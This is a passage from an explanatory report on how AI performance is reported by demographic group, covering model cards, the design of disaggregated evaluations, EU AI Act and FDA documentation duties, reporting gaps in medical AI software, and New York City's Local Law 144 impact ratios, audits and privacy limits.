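The choice among the three models again depends on the level of the floor. A wins with a floor of 80% accuracy and C with a floor of 82%. Mittelstadt and colleagues offer no formula for setting the floor and want the people responsible for each use to debate what level of harm is acceptable. With a floor of 85%, no model passes, and the developer has to collect more data or leave the system unused. Choosing by the gap, minimax, leximin or the average never rules out every model, because one of the available models always comes out best, however bad it is.

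## Subgroup reporting in model cards, medical devices and law

To choose a model by its worst group's score, or by a minimum score that every group must reach, a developer needs a score for each group. Outsiders can check that choice only if the developer publishes the scores. Researchers have asked for these scores since 2018, and the EU and New York City have since passed laws with reporting requirements. Counts of published documents show that makers of medical software still mostly leave out group scores.

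### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release every trained model with a "model card", a one- or two-page document on what the model is for and how well it works. They note that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly required clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender.

The "Factors" section of a model card lists whatever could change the model's performance, including groups of people, instruments such as the type of camera, and conditions such as lighting. It also states which of these factors the test covers and explains why any are left out. The "Metrics" section gives the performance measures, the decision threshold and the reasons for both. The "Quantitative Analyses" section gives the results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals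 where possible.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need to evaluate combinations of groups with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were all men.

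The first example card from Mitchell and colleagues describes a program that detects smiles, tested on the CelebA photographs. It gives four error rates for groups defined by age and gender, at a threshold of 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the program labels "smiling", and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels "not smiling". The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, or one minus precision, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that more training images of older men might help.

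Like precision for the toxic comments, the false discovery rate also depends on how common the label is. Suppose the program wrongly labels 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10% of smiling ones in every group. If 60 of 100 younger women are smiling, it labels 54 of them correctly and 4 unsmiling women wrongly, so 7% of its "smiling" labels are wrong. If only 30 of 100 older men are smiling, it labels 27 correctly and 7 unsmiling men wrongly, so 21% of its "smiling" labels are wrong. The rates differ only because older men smile less often in the photographs, but a reader who saw only the false discovery rates could not tell whether the program was worse at classifying older men's faces.

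The card lists race and skin type as relevant factors but gives no results for them, because CelebA has no such labels. The "Caveats" section discloses this, so a buyer can at least see that these factors are untested.

The second card covers two versions of Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The researchers made the test sentences by putting different identity words into templates, because real comments about some groups are toxic more often than comments about others. The first version did poorly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and they doubt that standards will soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards.

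### Choices behind the table

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the decisions needed to produce such a table. The first is the goal, which may be to show whether a gap exists or to find its cause. The next is who runs the test. Developers know their system's parts and can test it before release, but they often publish nothing. Outsiders are more credible, but they can usually only feed the system inputs and record its outputs, and most test products already on sale.

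The evaluator has to choose the groups. Race and gender are social categories, and labelling people by them can be difficult and intrusive. Skin tone and hairstyle are easier to observe, but results broken down by hairstyle don't show whether the system fails women. Barocas and colleagues warn against treating such features as stand-ins for race or gender.

Evaluators also decide which part of the system to test. A face recognition program can identify only the faces that a detection program has found. Suppose the detector finds 990 of 1,000 faces in one group and 900 of 1,000 in another, and the recognition program identifies 95% of the detected faces in each. A test that uses only detected faces gives a rate of 95% for both groups, but the whole system identifies about 94% of the first group and 85.5% of the second.

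Other differences between the groups can also distort the comparison. In NIST's face recognition tests, algorithms missed more matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but NIST noted that the time between the two photographs in each pair differed between the groups. An evaluator can hold such a factor constant, for example by testing only people without glasses, but that would hide the problem if glasses cause more errors for women than for men. Testing every combination of group and factor is more informative but needs much more data.

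The source of the data limits all of these choices.

| Source of test data | Cost | Group labels | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collection | Lowest | Often missing | Hard to obtain |
| Data scraped from the web | Higher than reuse in time, variable in money | Usually added by the evaluator | Hard to obtain |
| Records from the system's own use | Variable | May be missing | Sometimes possible |
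| New data collected from people | Highest | People can state their own | Easy to request |

Barocas and colleagues call an evaluation confirmatory if it tests a stated hypothesis and accounts for everything else that could affect performance. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory, meaning the results can suggest a performance gap but do not establish whether it is real or what causes it.

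The choice between reporting errors and reporting successes also affects how large a disparity looks. In one of their examples, a system wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, so the error rate for non-binary people is ten times as high. The corresponding rates of correct acceptance are 99% and 90%, so the rate for non-binary people is 91% of the rate for women. Error rates show the size of the harm more directly because they measure the share of people whom the system fails.

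### The EU AI Act and the FDA's draft guidance

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in its instructions for use, where appropriate, how the system performs on the specific people or groups it is meant for. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give both the overall accuracy and the accuracy for those people or groups. Neither provision lists the groups or sets a minimum score.

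These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The same article describes a grace period for some systems.

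The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations and to address bias early. A manufacturer could do both without publishing a result for each group. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the agency's "B-list" of planned documents, and Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026. Manufacturers would not have to follow even the final version, because such guidance is advisory.

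### Results by group in medical software

Researchers have counted how often makers of medical AI report how many people from each group took part in a test and, separately, how often they report how well the software worked for each group. A maker can report the number of women tested without reporting how well the software worked for them.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. Of these, 392 (72%) included the number of patients by age, sex, or race or ethnicity, but only 83 (15%) included the software's performance for at least one such group, and 77 (14%) included both. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray program, had the most studies, and 16 of its 34 included a result for at least one group.

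Official summaries contain even less. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices had no reported demographic characteristics for study participants, and 91.3% had no reported assessment of bias. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found more reporting among the 168 devices authorized in 2024, with summaries giving patients' sex for 43.5% and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. The two studies may have counted differently, so the contrast is weak evidence of improvement. The second study's figures also show only how often summaries described who took part, not how well the devices worked for them.

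*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product in Japan with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) had figures by make of scanner, which belong under "instruments" in a model card's factors. One program for finding lung nodules detected 65% of them on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 depending on the make.

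Manufacturers may have calculated a figure that is missing from the public summary and submitted it to the FDA. Hospitals choosing between products, however, have only what is public.

### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, is narrower than the EU's rules but specifies the calculation. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the figure that the auditor must calculate for each group:

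$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. The table shows five of the 14 combined groups in the department's invented example.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
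| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The lowest ratio is 0.98 by sex alone and 0.84 by race or ethnicity alone, so the combined groups again show the widest gap.

The ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, even if it rejected many good applicants. An employer can also level down, raising every other group's ratio by selecting fewer white men.

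For tools that give each applicant a score instead of a decision, the rule replaces a group's selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, object that this comparison ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of one group scores 90 and half 40, while half of a second group scores 55 and half 10. If the groups are equally large, the median lies between 40 and 55. Half of each group is above it, so the impact ratio is 1. But an employer who interviews only applicants scoring above 60 will interview nobody from the second group.

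Pooling can also hide gaps. Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different kinds of job. Suppose the tool selects 80% of men and 60% of women at one employer, and 20% of men and 15% of women at another. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.75 at both. If 200 men apply to each employer, while 300 women apply to the first and 100 to the second, the tool selects 200 of 400 men and 195 of 400 women, for a pooled ratio of 0.975.

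For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for the published audit results. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. As far as they know, the city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers or auditors replaced the old audit each time they posted a new one.

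The low number does not prove that employers are breaking the law, because the rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. *Null Compliance* (2024), which reports an earlier search, takes its title from this uncertainty. Enforcement has not resolved the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective and criticised its handling of complaints and its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

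### Privacy, missing labels and small groups

Reporting by group requires recording each person's group, and people may reasonably object to that. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of such records can harm people, and that some would rather have no evaluation. A published table can also reveal individual results. In the department's example for scoring tools, one group has four people, three of whom scored above the median. If all four had, any reader would have known that each of them scored above the median.

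Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal little about any one person. But the noise distorts the figures for small groups most. Barocas and colleagues describe collecting data more safely from paid participants who agree to the test and state their own age and gender, although this can place the burden on groups that are already disadvantaged. A 2026 amendment to EU law extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

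New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids auditors from guessing people's groups from their names, according to its list of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The ban prevents wrong labels but leaves many people out of the calculation. In the department's example, 250 people have no recorded sex or race. If just two of them were Black men whom the tool rejected, and the rate for white men stayed the same, the ratio for Black men would fall from 0.806 to 0.798. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing records could often change the conclusions of real audits in this way. The city requires employers to publish the number of people whose group is unknown. An auditor could also publish the highest and lowest ratios that the missing records allow.

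A single decision can change a small group's results a great deal. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 Native American women, their ratio would have been 0.90 instead of 0.79. The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which would remove the last three groups in the table above. The auditor must still justify each omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

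That is better than no disclosure, but the rule does not require a confidence interval, and the department has set no standard for statistical significance. Gerchick and colleagues report that 20% of the 386 impact ratios examined in *Null Compliance* had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. A confidence interval, or one of the pooled estimates described earlier, would give readers more information about these groups than a blank cell.

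### A table that invites a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the department confirms that an employer need not act on a poor result. In practice, readers compare the ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. The rule treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact, though the commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb". In *Null Compliance*, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8.

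A pass mark gives employers and auditors a reason to choose data that meet it. In the city's example, leaving out the three smallest groups raises the lowest ratio from 0.789 to 0.806. A pass mark can also direct attention to the wrong gap. Native American women fail with a selection rate 11 points below that of white men, but this gap is less than one standard error of the difference, so chance could easily explain it. The rate for Black men passes, although it is 10 points below that of white men, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. This is stronger evidence of a real difference, though not conclusive with 13 groups to compare.

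Withholding the table would not solve this, because an overall selection rate would show neither gap. The city already requires employers to publish the counts and rates next to the ratios, which lets readers make the comparison above. It does not require them to say what they will do about a low ratio.

State law may give employers a reason to act. Since December 2025, New York State's human rights law has expressly allowed claims over hiring practices that have a discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend it. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers that it is risky to use a tool when their data show such an effect. By contrast, an executive order of April 2025 directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority.
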